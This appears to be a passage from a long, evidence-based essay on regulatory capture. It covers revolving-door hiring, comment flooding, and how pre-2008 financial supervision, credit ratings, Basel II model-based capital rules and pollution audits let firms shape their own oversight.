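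There is little evidence that the revolving door makes regulators softer on average. There is good evidence that officials do favours for particular firms when a decision is discretionary and obscure, though it comes from the one agency where researchers could test this closely. Banning officials from taking industry jobs might stop those favours, but it could also keep good people from joining. Agencies already struggle to keep staff. Lucca and colleagues found that 88% of people who started in bank regulation in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later.

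Even if it doesn't make regulators lenient, the revolving door may help some firms more than others. Brezis and Cariolle studied the 20 biggest diversified American banks and found that the top five were more likely to hire the regulators with the most "bureaucratic capital", roughly the knowledge and connections that officials build up in office. Such hiring would be a step towards entry-barrier capture if it helped the big banks get rules that their smaller rivals could not meet.

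### Too little information, and too much

Even officials who want no favours or industry job need facts, and the industry usually has most of them. Between visits, bank supervisors rely on quarterly accounts that the banks prepare. Agarwal and colleagues found some evidence that banks adjusted these accounts before visits from the tougher federal examiners. Reported bad loans, expenses and profits began to shift in the two quarters before a visit.

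Firms can also gain control of a rule by supplying so much information that others lack the time and money to deal with it. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, calls this "information capture." American law requires an agency that proposes a rule to consider everything people send in, and puts almost no limit on how much they send. Firms with large technical and legal staffs send letters, data, follow-up memos and petitions, and ask for meetings, until agency staff fall behind. Public-interest groups can't afford to read it all, so they drop out. A firm can then win without persuading anyone, because nobody is left to tell the agency which of the industry's points are wrong or irrelevant.

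Wagner argues that industry influence can reach even officials who are determined to resist it, and even when firms aren't trying to manipulate anything. Such influence does not fit easily within Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires intent, but it would meet the two-part test if the resulting rule harmed the public.

Industry influence is easiest to measure in public comments on draft rules. Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that only comments from business influenced the final rules, and that this influence grew as business supplied a larger share of the comments. According to the Center for American Progress, business supplied 57% of comments and public-interest groups 6%. For the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) rules on toxic air pollution, the shares were 81% and 4%.

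Detailed comments may matter more than the total number of comments. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study by Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of 90 EPA rules. Regulated firms filed the vast majority of the comments detailed enough that the agency had to answer them to satisfy a court. They also dominated the informal meetings. Groups representing the people the rules would protect filed a few general comments.

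Lobbying continues after an agency has drafted a rule. The White House's regulatory review office, OIRA, reviews major rules before agencies issue them, and outside groups can ask to meet its staff. Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee found that more lobbying at OIRA was associated with larger changes to rules, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*. The lobbying may not have caused the changes, because groups presumably lobby hardest over the rules they think they can change.

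These studies are good evidence of influence but much weaker evidence of harm. Business comments may have more influence because they contain more facts, and an agency that corrects a technical mistake after a company points it out has done its job. Showing capture would require evidence that the changes made the rules worse for the public, which counting comments can't provide.

### When regulators think like the industry

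Engstrom (2013) describes a kind of capture that works through "the creeping colonization of ideas", in which an industry gets regulators to think as it does. James Kwak, a law professor, set out the best-known account of this cultural capture in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. Kwak distinguished three routes:

- *Identity.* Regulators lean towards the views of people they see as members of their own group, such as fellow economists or fellow believers in free markets.
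- *Status.* They lean towards the views of people they look up to, because those people are richer, more successful or apparently cleverer.
- *Relationships.* They lean towards the views of people they know and will have to meet again.

Kwak expected these routes to matter most when the issues are complex and the evidence is inconclusive, since people then rely more on who is speaking.

The New York Fed supervises many of the largest American banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the crisis. Beim interviewed staff for his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*. Some of them thought that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks, and so had looked less hard for problems and pushed less hard to fix them. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I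 saw the capture set in."

This fits the relationships route best, because supervisors worked inside the banks, saw the same people every day and needed their cooperation. But the need for cooperation is also an information problem, and it would lead even a supervisor who neither liked nor respected the bankers to defer to them. The evidence on identity and status is thinner.

Much of what Beim heard concerned the New York Fed's own hierarchy. Staff were afraid to contradict their bosses, and seeking consensus watered down their findings. A timid organisation can be lax without any influence from industry. The interviews also took place after the crash, when everyone knew which warnings had mattered, and Beim had no second regulator for comparison. The report makes cultural capture at the New York Fed plausible, but its evidence can't distinguish capture from ordinary bureaucratic caution.

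deHaan and colleagues checked whether SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms got gentler results and found no systematic difference, which is a small piece of evidence against the identity route. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) regard the research on SEC enforcement staff as inconclusive and focus instead on the heads of the SEC's divisions, who may bring the industry's biases with them from the private sector. That worry is reasonable, since division heads have much more power to set priorities than trial lawyers do, but it is harder to test because there are so few division heads.

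Cultural capture looks just like honest agreement. Suppose a supervisor in 2005 believed that large banks could manage their own risks. That belief might have come from years of lunches with bankers, or from the economics of the time, which also convinced many people with no ties to banking. Either way, the supervisor would be sincere and would write the same memos. The 2008 crash doesn't show where the belief came from, because beliefs formed without industry influence can also be wrong.

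A better test would vary how long examiners work with a bank while holding the evidence fixed. An agency could randomly assign examiners to banks for either one year or five, then have both groups score the same files. If the five-year examiners were more lenient, the longer contact would be the cause, but they might be lenient because they had learned more about the bank. Later events could help distinguish knowledge from bias. If the five-year examiners knew better, the banks they scored leniently should do well, whereas if those banks failed more often than their scores implied, familiarity had probably clouded the examiners' judgement.

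## How did financial firms police themselves before 2008?

By the 1990s, the belief that large banks could manage their own risks was close to official doctrine in Washington. Its most influential advocate was Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006. In 1994, he said he saw "nothing involved in Federal regulation which makes it superior to market regulation", according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The Financial Crisis and the Role of Federal Regulators* (2010), the transcript of an October 2008 hearing.

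Greenspan reasoned that a bank's shareholders want it to be careful because they lose their money if it fails. The firms that lend to it or trade with it, its *counterparties*, can lose money too, so they watch it and charge more, or stop dealing with it, when it takes too much risk. *Deregulation Redux*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, quotes him calling this "private market regulation" in 1997. He thought the real question was whether government intervention would strengthen or weaken it.

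There is a decent case for relying on financial firms to check risks themselves. John Snow, Treasury Secretary from 2003 to 2006, told a House committee that traders may treat regulation as a government seal of approval and check less themselves. Alan Greenspan, who had spent ten years with a major international bank, thought its loan officers knew far more about the risks than the Fed's best regulators.

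At the hearing, five weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, Greenspan said he was in "shocked disbelief" that lenders' self-interest had not protected their shareholders. When the chairman, Henry Waxman, asked whether he had been wrong, he answered, "Partially." He said he had found "a flaw in the model" through which he saw the world, but he still thought derivatives markets worked well, apart from credit default swaps.

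Greenspan blamed investors' demand for mortgage securities, which let lenders sell their loans so quickly that they had little reason to check whether borrowers could pay. This explains careless lending better than it explains the biggest losses. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, UBS and the insurer AIG were among the firms that lost the most on repackaged mortgage securities, because they had kept the pieces they thought safest. These firms had plenty at stake but misjudged the risk. According to Worth's *Lessons from the Fall*, Citigroup's chief executive told the Commission that a $40 billion holding of mortgage securities "would not in any way have excited my attention".

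Self-interest is a limited check on risk-taking, even when a firm judges its risks correctly. The owners of a highly leveraged firm have little of their own money at stake, and losses beyond their capital fall on lenders or, if the government steps in, on taxpayers.

When private restraint failed, regulators sometimes lacked the legal power to act and sometimes had it but did not use it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission stressed the second problem, concluding that regulators had "ample power in many arenas" and chose not to use it. Congress can supply a missing power by passing a law, but a new power does little good if the agency leaves its existing ones unused.

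### The supervisor that banks could leave

The five largest American investment banks were Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. The SEC regulated their broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities and hold customers' accounts, but the banks took much of their risk in other parts of the group. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman from 2005, explained in his *Address to the Security Traders 12th Annual Washington Conference* (2008) that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 gave no agency a mandate to supervise an investment bank's whole group. The Act offered a voluntary scheme, which only one investment bank, Lazard, joined. The four largest were ineligible because they owned specialised banks.

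The five investment banks wanted a supervisor because a European Union directive threatened to restrict their European business unless a regulator oversaw each group as a whole. In 2004 the SEC created the voluntary Consolidated Supervised Entities (CSE) programme, and all five parent companies agreed to let it supervise their whole groups. In return, each bank's broker-dealer could use the bank's own mathematical models to calculate how much capital it needed. Critics later blamed this concession for the banks' high leverage, though this is disputed.

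The SEC expected each group to have capital equal to at least 10% of its *risk-weighted* assets, a measure that counts safer assets at only a fraction of their value. The SEC set no limit on leverage, the ratio of total assets to capital. A bank with $100 of assets and $3 of capital has leverage of about 33 to 1. If the rules count its assets at a quarter of their value on average, its risk-weighted capital ratio is $3 divided by $25, or 12%, which is above the 10% minimum.

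Bear Stearns had leverage of about 33 to 1 and stayed above the 10% line until it collapsed in March 2008. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit that a senator requested after the collapse, found that:

- The SEC admitted four of the five banks, including Bear, before it had finished inspecting them.
- SEC staff knew that Bear's mortgage holdings exceeded the bank's own internal limits, but made no effort to reduce them.
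- They knew that Bear had too few risk managers, some of whom at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities, and missed chances to press the bank about it.
- They let the banks' internal auditors do critical work that the programme's rules assigned to outside auditors.

The auditors' expert, finance professor Albert Kyle, found no sign that the SEC had required or even pressed Bear Stearns to raise capital before March 2008. The SEC's supervision programme had only about 25 staff.

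Greenspan was right that a firm can understand its risks better than its regulator does. The SEC's stress test assumed that a bank could always borrow against good collateral. Managers at Bear Stearns were less confident, and by November 2006 they were arranging committed loans in advance and planning for a 60-day crisis in which such borrowing might dry up. Bear's cash and other liquid assets rose from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to a high of $21 billion in early March 2008, but the firm raised no new capital in either year.

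Bear Stearns made itself harder for outsiders to judge. Investors and rating agencies studied its quarter-end leverage, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Bear sold assets just before each quarter ended to lower that figure. SEC staff believed as early as 2006 that Bear was managing its quarter-end balance sheet. Counterparties can't properly discipline a firm whose published figures make it look safer than it is.

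SEC Chairman Christopher Cox said that Bear Stearns's liquid assets fell from $12 billion to $2 billion in two days, as lenders refused to lend even against high-quality securities. JPMorgan Chase bought Bear with more than $29 billion in government assistance, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010). By late September 2008, Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies supervised by the Federal Reserve.

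SEC Chairman Cox announced the end of the CSE programme on 26 September 2008. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work". He said the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme from the beginning. His successor, Schapiro (2010), also pointed to the lack of an adequate statutory framework.

Cox described the SEC as lacking power, but his own staff disagreed. In their reply to the Inspector General, they said they had always believed they could make a bank and its parent company raise capital or shrink. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also thought the SEC could have required more capital and halted risky practices. Leaving the programme would also have been awkward for a bank, because it would still have needed a supervisor acceptable to European regulators. The SEC seems to have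 had more bargaining power than it used.

The staff called the audit fundamentally flawed and complained that Kyle had spent only three hours with them. They also argued that no regulator's standards had anticipated a run on *secured* lending. Cox said at the House hearing that the same capital standards had proved insufficient for commercial banks, whose supervision was compulsory. This is a good reason not to blame everything on the voluntary design, and a compulsory programme with the same 10% test would also have passed Bear Stearns.

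### How Congress put derivatives out of reach

In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, asked for public comment on whether over-the-counter derivatives needed stricter rules. Its chair, Brooksley Born, was not yet proposing any. Greenspan, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt publicly objected the same day. They argued that just asking could cast doubt on whether existing contracts were legal, a reasonable worry in a market worth trillions of dollars.

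Four months later, Long-Term Capital Management, a large hedge fund, nearly failed. According to *Deregulation Redux*, the fund had borrowed money to buy risky debt and signed derivatives contracts covering more than $1 trillion. Because it had negotiated the contracts privately, the market did not know how large its positions were or how little collateral it had posted. The Fed feared that the losses would spread and persuaded 14 banks and securities firms to put $3.6 billion into the fund.

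Many of the fund's counterparties were among the world's largest banks, the firms Greenspan expected to keep watch. They had lent to it and traded with it without seeing the danger. But Greenspan took the rescue as evidence that a diverse financial system could absorb shocks. About a month after the rescue, Congress temporarily barred the CFTC from writing new rules for these derivatives.

In December 2000 the Commodity Futures Modernization Act made the exemption permanent. It removed most over-the-counter derivatives between large institutions from CFTC and SEC oversight, except for some powers against fraud. Greenspan and other senior officials had recommended an exemption the year before. Greenspan held to this position after the energy trader Enron collapsed and investigators found that it had manipulated energy markets. In 2002 he wrote to the Senate that he saw no public policy case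 for regulating energy derivatives.

At the 2008 hearing, Greenspan and Cox both said in the Act's defense that credit default swaps were a tiny part of the market when officials first debated the exemption, and that most derivatives then dealt with interest rates and currencies. This is a fair answer to the charge of poor foresight, but the Act also took away a power that regulators could have kept and used when the market changed. By October 2008, according to Cox, the swaps covered debt with a face value of $58 trillion, which was much more than sellers could expect to pay. Firms could not tell who was exposed to whom, and no agency had the authority to make them disclose their exposures.

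AIG, the largest American insurer, had sold credit default swaps on mortgage-related securities worth about $79 billion. Insurers must hold reserves against claims, but no law required AIG to hold them against its swaps. Many buyers asked for no collateral at first because AIG had a top credit rating. The contracts let them demand cash later if the securities lost value or AIG's rating fell, and both happened in 2007 and 2008. AIG could not meet the demands and was also losing cash in its securities-lending business, so the Fed agreed on 16 September 2008 to lend it $85 billion.

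The Commission found that AIG's senior managers had not known the terms and risks of the contracts. The buyers were some of the most sophisticated banks in the world, and they had the strongest possible reason to ask whether AIG could pay. Several of them did start demanding cash in 2007, but by then AIG had already sold the swaps. (Born later served on the Commission, so one of the people who judged the derivatives exemption had fought against it.)

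### A mortgage rule that came too late

The Federal Reserve had the power to regulate mortgage lending well before the crisis. The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 (HOEPA) set special protections for the most expensive home loans and required the Fed to prohibit unfair and deceptive practices in mortgage lending generally. This authority covered independent mortgage companies, which no federal banking agency routinely examined, as well as banks. The Commission said only the Fed could have set prudent lending standards, and called its failure to do so the "prime example" of official inaction.

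The Fed made one early attempt to extend protections to more mortgage borrowers. In 2001 it lowered the interest-rate threshold above which the special protections of the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act (HOEPA) applied, and it counted more fees towards the law's separate fee threshold. Lenders adjusted their rates and fees to stay below the new thresholds, and the protections covered only about 1% of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit). The Fed did not use its broader power over unfair practices to set standards for the rest.

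At the House hearing, Greenspan recalled that Edward Gramlich, a Fed governor, had come to him around 2000 with concerns about predatory lending. Greenspan told Gramlich he doubted intervention would work. He then assumed that a subcommittee of the Fed's board would make proposals if it thought the problem was serious enough, but it made none. Waxman said the Treasury and the federal housing department had also urged the Fed to act.

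Greenspan said he had voted for virtually every regulatory action the board moved forward. Waxman replied that Greenspan had never had to vote on rules that nobody put before the board. Both statements can be true, because an agency can leave a power unused for years without anyone formally deciding to.

In July 2008 the Fed finally used its broad authority under the 1994 law. Its new rule made lenders verify the income of borrowers taking out higher-priced loans and check that they could repay. The rule took effect in October 2009, a year after Greenspan told the House committee that the subprime market had "virtually disappeared".

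Nobody knows how many bad loans the same rule would have stopped in, say, 2003. Some lenders would have looked for ways around it, as they had with the thresholds. But the Fed wrote the 2008 rule without new powers from Congress, so a lack of authority doesn't explain the delay.

### Picking a regulator

An American bank's charter determines its main regulator, and a bank can change its charter. Before the crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) regulated savings institutions, or "thrifts", and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency regulated national banks. Both agencies got most of their funding from fees on the institutions they supervised, so each had a financial reason to attract and keep them.

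Greenspan saw competition between regulators as a safeguard. In 1994 he argued against merging the banking agencies, because their fear of losing banks to one another had "inhibited excessive regulation". A regulator with no rivals can indeed be arbitrary, but the fear of losing a bank also discourages regulators from being strict when they should be. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that letting firms choose their regulators had become "a race to the weakest supervisor".

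The OTS publicly favored cutting regulation. In 2003 its director, James Gilleran, posed for a photograph with John Reich, the vice chairman of the FDIC, and three banking industry representatives. They were using a chainsaw and pruning shears to cut the red tape around a stack of regulations. The FDIC printed the picture in its annual report, and Reich later ran the OTS.

Three of the firms under the OTS became famous failures, though they implicate it to different degrees.

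Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, gave up its national bank charter in March 2007 and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Less than a year later it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. The move is a clear case of a troubled firm choosing a new regulator, but Countrywide had already made most of its bad loans by then, so the OTS bears little of the blame for them.

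Washington Mutual was the largest thrift regulated by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), and paid between 12% and 15% of the agency's revenue. Senate investigators later found that OTS examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies there between 2004 and 2008. The OTS had the legal power to make the thrift fix them, but kept its overall rating at 2, the second-best score, until early 2008. That September, Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in American history. The fees don't prove why the OTS held back, but a regulator that depends on one firm for an eighth of its income has an obvious reason to keep that firm happy.

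The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) oversaw the whole AIG insurance group because AIG owned a small savings bank. Congress had left the swaps market without a regulator, but AIG, the most dangerous seller, did have a supervisor. John Reich, the OTS director, later told investigators that even in September 2008 he had no idea how large AIG's swap liabilities were. Congress abolished the OTS in its 2010 banking reform.

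### Why regulators left powers unused

Belief in self-correcting markets was one reason regulators held back, but lobbying could also deter officials who did not share that belief. Levitt, who ran the SEC from 1993 to 2001, told the Commission that when lobbyists learned the agency was planning a rule, they complained to the members of Congress who oversaw the SEC. Those members then sent the agency letter after letter of complex questions and summoned its officials to hearings. Levitt called this "kind of a blood sport" and said that responding took up much of the agency's time and discouraged it from writing rules. The financial industry spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying in the decade before the crash.

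Bank supervisors faced a less overt form of this pressure. Richard Spillenkothen, who directed banking supervision at the Fed until 2006, wrote that supervisors knew they could look heavy-handed or out of step with the Fed's public position if they forcefully challenged a bank's management before its results deteriorated. But a highly leveraged bank can fail soon after its results turn bad, so a supervisor who waits for losses may have no time left to act.

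Some regulatory powers were largely ineffective in practice. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act made the Fed the supervisor of large financial groups such as Citigroup, but required it to rely as far as possible on other agencies' examinations of their subsidiaries. Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that this made it hard for any one regulator to see all the risks in a group.

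The Commission also blamed regulators for not asking Congress for the powers they lacked. (Three of its dissenting members, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, rejected as too simplistic the idea that too little regulation caused the crisis.) Cox formally asked for authority over credit default swaps only in September 2008, the month AIG collapsed. But asking did not always work, as when Snow asked Congress in 2003 and again in 2005 for a stronger regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies. Congress did not create one until July 2008, less than six weeks before the government took over both companies.

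## What happens when firms pay for or calculate their own risk ratings?

Before 2008, financial regulators often relied on private firms to measure risk. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission noted that some investors had to rely on credit ratings and that some capital rules depended on them, yet the firms selling the debt chose and paid the agencies that rated it. From 2007, large banks could also base their capital requirements on their own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default. In both arrangements, firms influenced or produced the numbers that the rules used. Public authorities could still enforce those rules, so neither arrangement was self-regulation in the strict sense.

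### How risky loans became AAA securities

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to pay its debts. The three main agencies are Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, and their best rating is AAA. In Fitch's historical figures, reproduced in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009), the chance of default within ten years is 0.19% for an AAA corporate bond and about 10% for one rated BB+, just below "investment grade".

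Banks could make AAA securities out of much riskier debts by pooling them and dividing up the losses unequally. Coval and colleagues give the example of three bonds that each pay $1 but have a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. A bank pools the bonds and sells three claims on the pool, or *tranches*, of $1 each. The junior tranche takes the first loss and the middle tranche the second. The senior tranche loses money only if all three bonds default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%. If these are ten-year probabilities, the senior tranche is safe enough for an AAA rating, although every bond in the pool is roughly a BB+.

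This only works if the bonds rarely default together. Suppose that, one time in ten, something like a nationwide fall in house prices ties the three bonds together, so that they either all default or all survive. Each bond still has a 10% chance of default overall, but the tranches change:

| Tranche | Defaults if | Bonds independent | Bonds tied together one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | any bond defaults | 27.1% | 25.4% |
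| Middle | two or more default | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Senior | all three default | 0.1% | 1.1% |

The expected loss on the whole pool is the same in both cases. In the second, the junior tranche is slightly safer, but the senior tranche is 11 times as likely to default and would drop from AAA to AA− on Fitch's scale. An agency could therefore estimate every bond's risk perfectly and still badly misjudge the risk of the senior tranche.

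Banks also repeated the process. Many *collateralized debt obligations* (CDOs), which are pools of debt divided into tranches, held the lower tranches of earlier mortgage securities. Each round turned some of the riskier leftovers into new AAA securities and made the ratings more sensitive to small errors in the original estimates. Roughly 60% of such products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bond issues.

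### How an issuer could shop for a rating

Under the issuer-pays model, the firm that wants the rating chooses and pays the agency. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how this worked for CDOs. The banks that arranged them had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the likely result before they requested a rating and could adjust a deal to get the rating they wanted. If a bank and an agency could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and try a different agency.

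Shopping for ratings can inflate them even when every agency is honest. Suppose a CDO deserves a AAA rating on 75% of its value, and three agencies estimate the share at 70%, 75% and 80%. The agencies are right on average, but the bank will hire the one that estimated 80%. If this keeps happening, the strictest agency loses business and has a reason to relax its standards.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. If shopping were the whole problem, the tranches with two ratings should have been safer, because the bank had less opportunity to hide an unfavourable opinion. The agencies also adjusted their ratings upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This suggests that they were lowering their standards to match each other, and that a second opinion was not much of a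 safeguard when the same customer was paying for both.

### Did payment change the ratings?

Griffin and Tang had data from one of the three big rating agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each CDO, they compared the share of its value that the agency's own model would have rated AAA with the share that the agency actually rated AAA. The actual share was larger in 84% of cases, and on average by 12.1 percentage points. For the CDOs with the least favourable model results, the AAA share averaged 42.6% under the model and 69.4% in the actual ratings. The agency added almost nothing to the AAA share of CDOs with the most favourable results.

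The obvious factors that a model might leave out and analysts could rightly consider, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses, did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Griffin and Tang also found that, before April 2007, more than nine in ten of the AAA securities met only the agency's AA standard for default risk. They estimate that if the agency had followed its own model and standards, these securities would have had an average rating of BBB and been worth about 20% less.

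Investigators found very little direct evidence of misconduct. S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that the SEC had found no sign that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang thought this seemed correct, because a review of more than two million emails had found only a few embarrassing ones. In the best known, an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it." As with patent examiners, the bias shows up when researchers compare many decisions, even if no single one looks corrupt.

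These results show that the agency was lenient, but they can't show that issuer-pays was the reason, because issuers paid for all the ratings. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) examines a case where the payer changed. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but S&P went on charging investors until 1974. During that period, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

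Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, either because the expected fee was higher or because the borrower was weaker. The higher ratings could have been more accurate if S&P had been too harsh when investors paid, but a general correction of that harshness would probably not have followed the fees so closely.

Competition between rating agencies does not obviously make ratings more accurate. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines Fitch's growth into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. As Fitch grew, the two older agencies' ratings rose, matched market yields less closely and became worse at predicting default. In most industries new competitors have to offer customers something better, but issuers pay for their own ratings and may simply want higher ones.

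This finding is less secure than the one about S&P's switch, because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were rising for other reasons. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, tried to correct for this and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. It's unclear whether competition made corporate bond ratings worse, though the evidence on CDOs suggests that it made CDO ratings somewhat worse.

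### Reputation and honest mistakes

The agencies' defenders reasonably argue that issuers pay for a rating because investors believe it, so an agency that sells false ratings destroys the reputation its business depends on. Evidence from the 1970s partly supports this argument, since S&P did not raise its ratings where little money was at stake.

However, the agency collects its fee straight away, while the damage to its reputation may come years later, if at all. In 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured products such as CDOs and 32% from corporate bonds. Coval and colleagues report that when the market collapsed, the revenue from structured products disappeared almost overnight and the agencies' share prices fell by half. By then, investors had already bought the securities. Outside pressure may work better than reputation alone. *Does competition improve sovereign credit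 rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found that regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to gain market share.

Honest error must explain part of the failure too. The agencies had learned their trade by rating one company at a time, which doesn't require an estimate of how often many borrowers will default together. The banks' losses on the securities they kept also suggest that many people believed the ratings. By October 2008, according to *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010), CDOs backed by mortgage-related and similar securities had cost Citigroup $34.1 billion and Merrill Lynch, which arranged such CDOs itself, $26.1 billion. (The employees who earned fees from arranging the deals may have known more than their senior managers did.)

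But honest error does not explain why one agency's adjustments favoured the issuer so heavily, or why S&P's ratings rose where it had more to gain. Error and bias can also combine. When nobody knows the right assumption about house prices, an analyst under pressure can choose an optimistic one without feeling dishonest, and the choice is hard to prove wrong at the time.

### When banks calculate their own capital requirements

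Regulators had a good reason to let banks estimate risk. The first Basel agreement, an international standard from 1988, sorted bank assets into a few broad categories and required the same amount of capital for everything in a category. A bank could therefore earn more, without holding more capital, by choosing the riskiest loans in each category. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, was meant to fix this by requiring more capital for riskier loans.

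Under Basel II, a bank needs capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets. In the standard approach, an unsecured loan to a company with no external rating has a risk weight of 100%, so a loan of €10 million requires €800,000. In the model-based approach, the bank estimates how likely the company is to default within a year, and a formula converts the estimate into a risk weight. If the other inputs have their standard values (a 45% loss in a default and a maturity of 2.5 years), the same loan requires:

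| Bank's estimate of the chance of default | Risk weight | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 105.6% | €845,000 |
| 1.0% | 92.3% | €739,000 |
| 0.5% | 69.6% | €557,000 |

A bank that reports a loan's default probability as 0.5% when it is really 1% can hold €182,000 less capital than it should, a reduction of about a quarter, though the loan is no safer. Cutting an estimate from 1.5% to 1% saves only €106,000. A small understatement therefore saves the most capital on loans that already look safe.

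Banks couldn't just make the numbers up. Supervisors had to approve each model, and a bank had to have used it internally for at least three years. Approval came one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates determined its capital requirement for some loans but not for others. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this to test whether the incentive changed the estimates. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 adopted the new approach, and they made about half of the loans. These are the results for those 45 banks from 2008 to 2012:

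| | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate (lowest and highest year) | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The default estimates used to set capital were too low in all five years, including the recovery after 2009. Estimates that weren't used for this purpose were about right in 2008 and slightly too pessimistic afterwards. By a rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the required capital for the loans under the new approach by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

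The two groups of loans may have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from more than one bank. For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of the chance of default were 22% to 29% lower when the estimate affected the bank's capital requirement. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower estimates than better-capitalised banks for the same company.

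The banks charged *higher* interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk. This counts against the innocent explanation that companies tend to borrow from whichever bank has the most optimistic view of them. That could produce overly optimistic estimates without any bank shading its numbers, just as rating shopping can inflate ratings without a dishonest agency. Behn and colleagues think the banks probably exploited their discretion, but do not allege fraud.

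It is harder to say whether the supervisors were captured. The largest banks gained, increasing their lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed with the standard approach. But supervisors were checking hundreds of models one at a time and couldn't see the interest rates, so they may have missed the problem. Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors could solve it by building the models themselves, since banks would adapt to those too.

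The Basel Committee, which writes the international banking standards, agreed in 2017 to limit how far a bank can use its own models to reduce its capital requirement below the level set by the standard approach. The European Union began phasing in this floor in 2025. The floor limits the benefit of optimistic estimates without requiring a supervisor to prove that any particular estimate is wrong.

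### An experiment with the auditor's incentives

The best evidence on how to fix such conflicts comes from factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, the most polluting plants there needed a yearly audit from a certified private firm or an engineering college. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. But plants that used private firms chose and paid their own auditors. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

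Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to new rules, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
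- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. The new rules reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

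The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Where a regulator rarely punishes anyone, better audits might change the reports without reducing pollution.

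The experiment made all four changes at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. For example, re-checks achieve less if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and a higher fee achieves less if nobody checks the work. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

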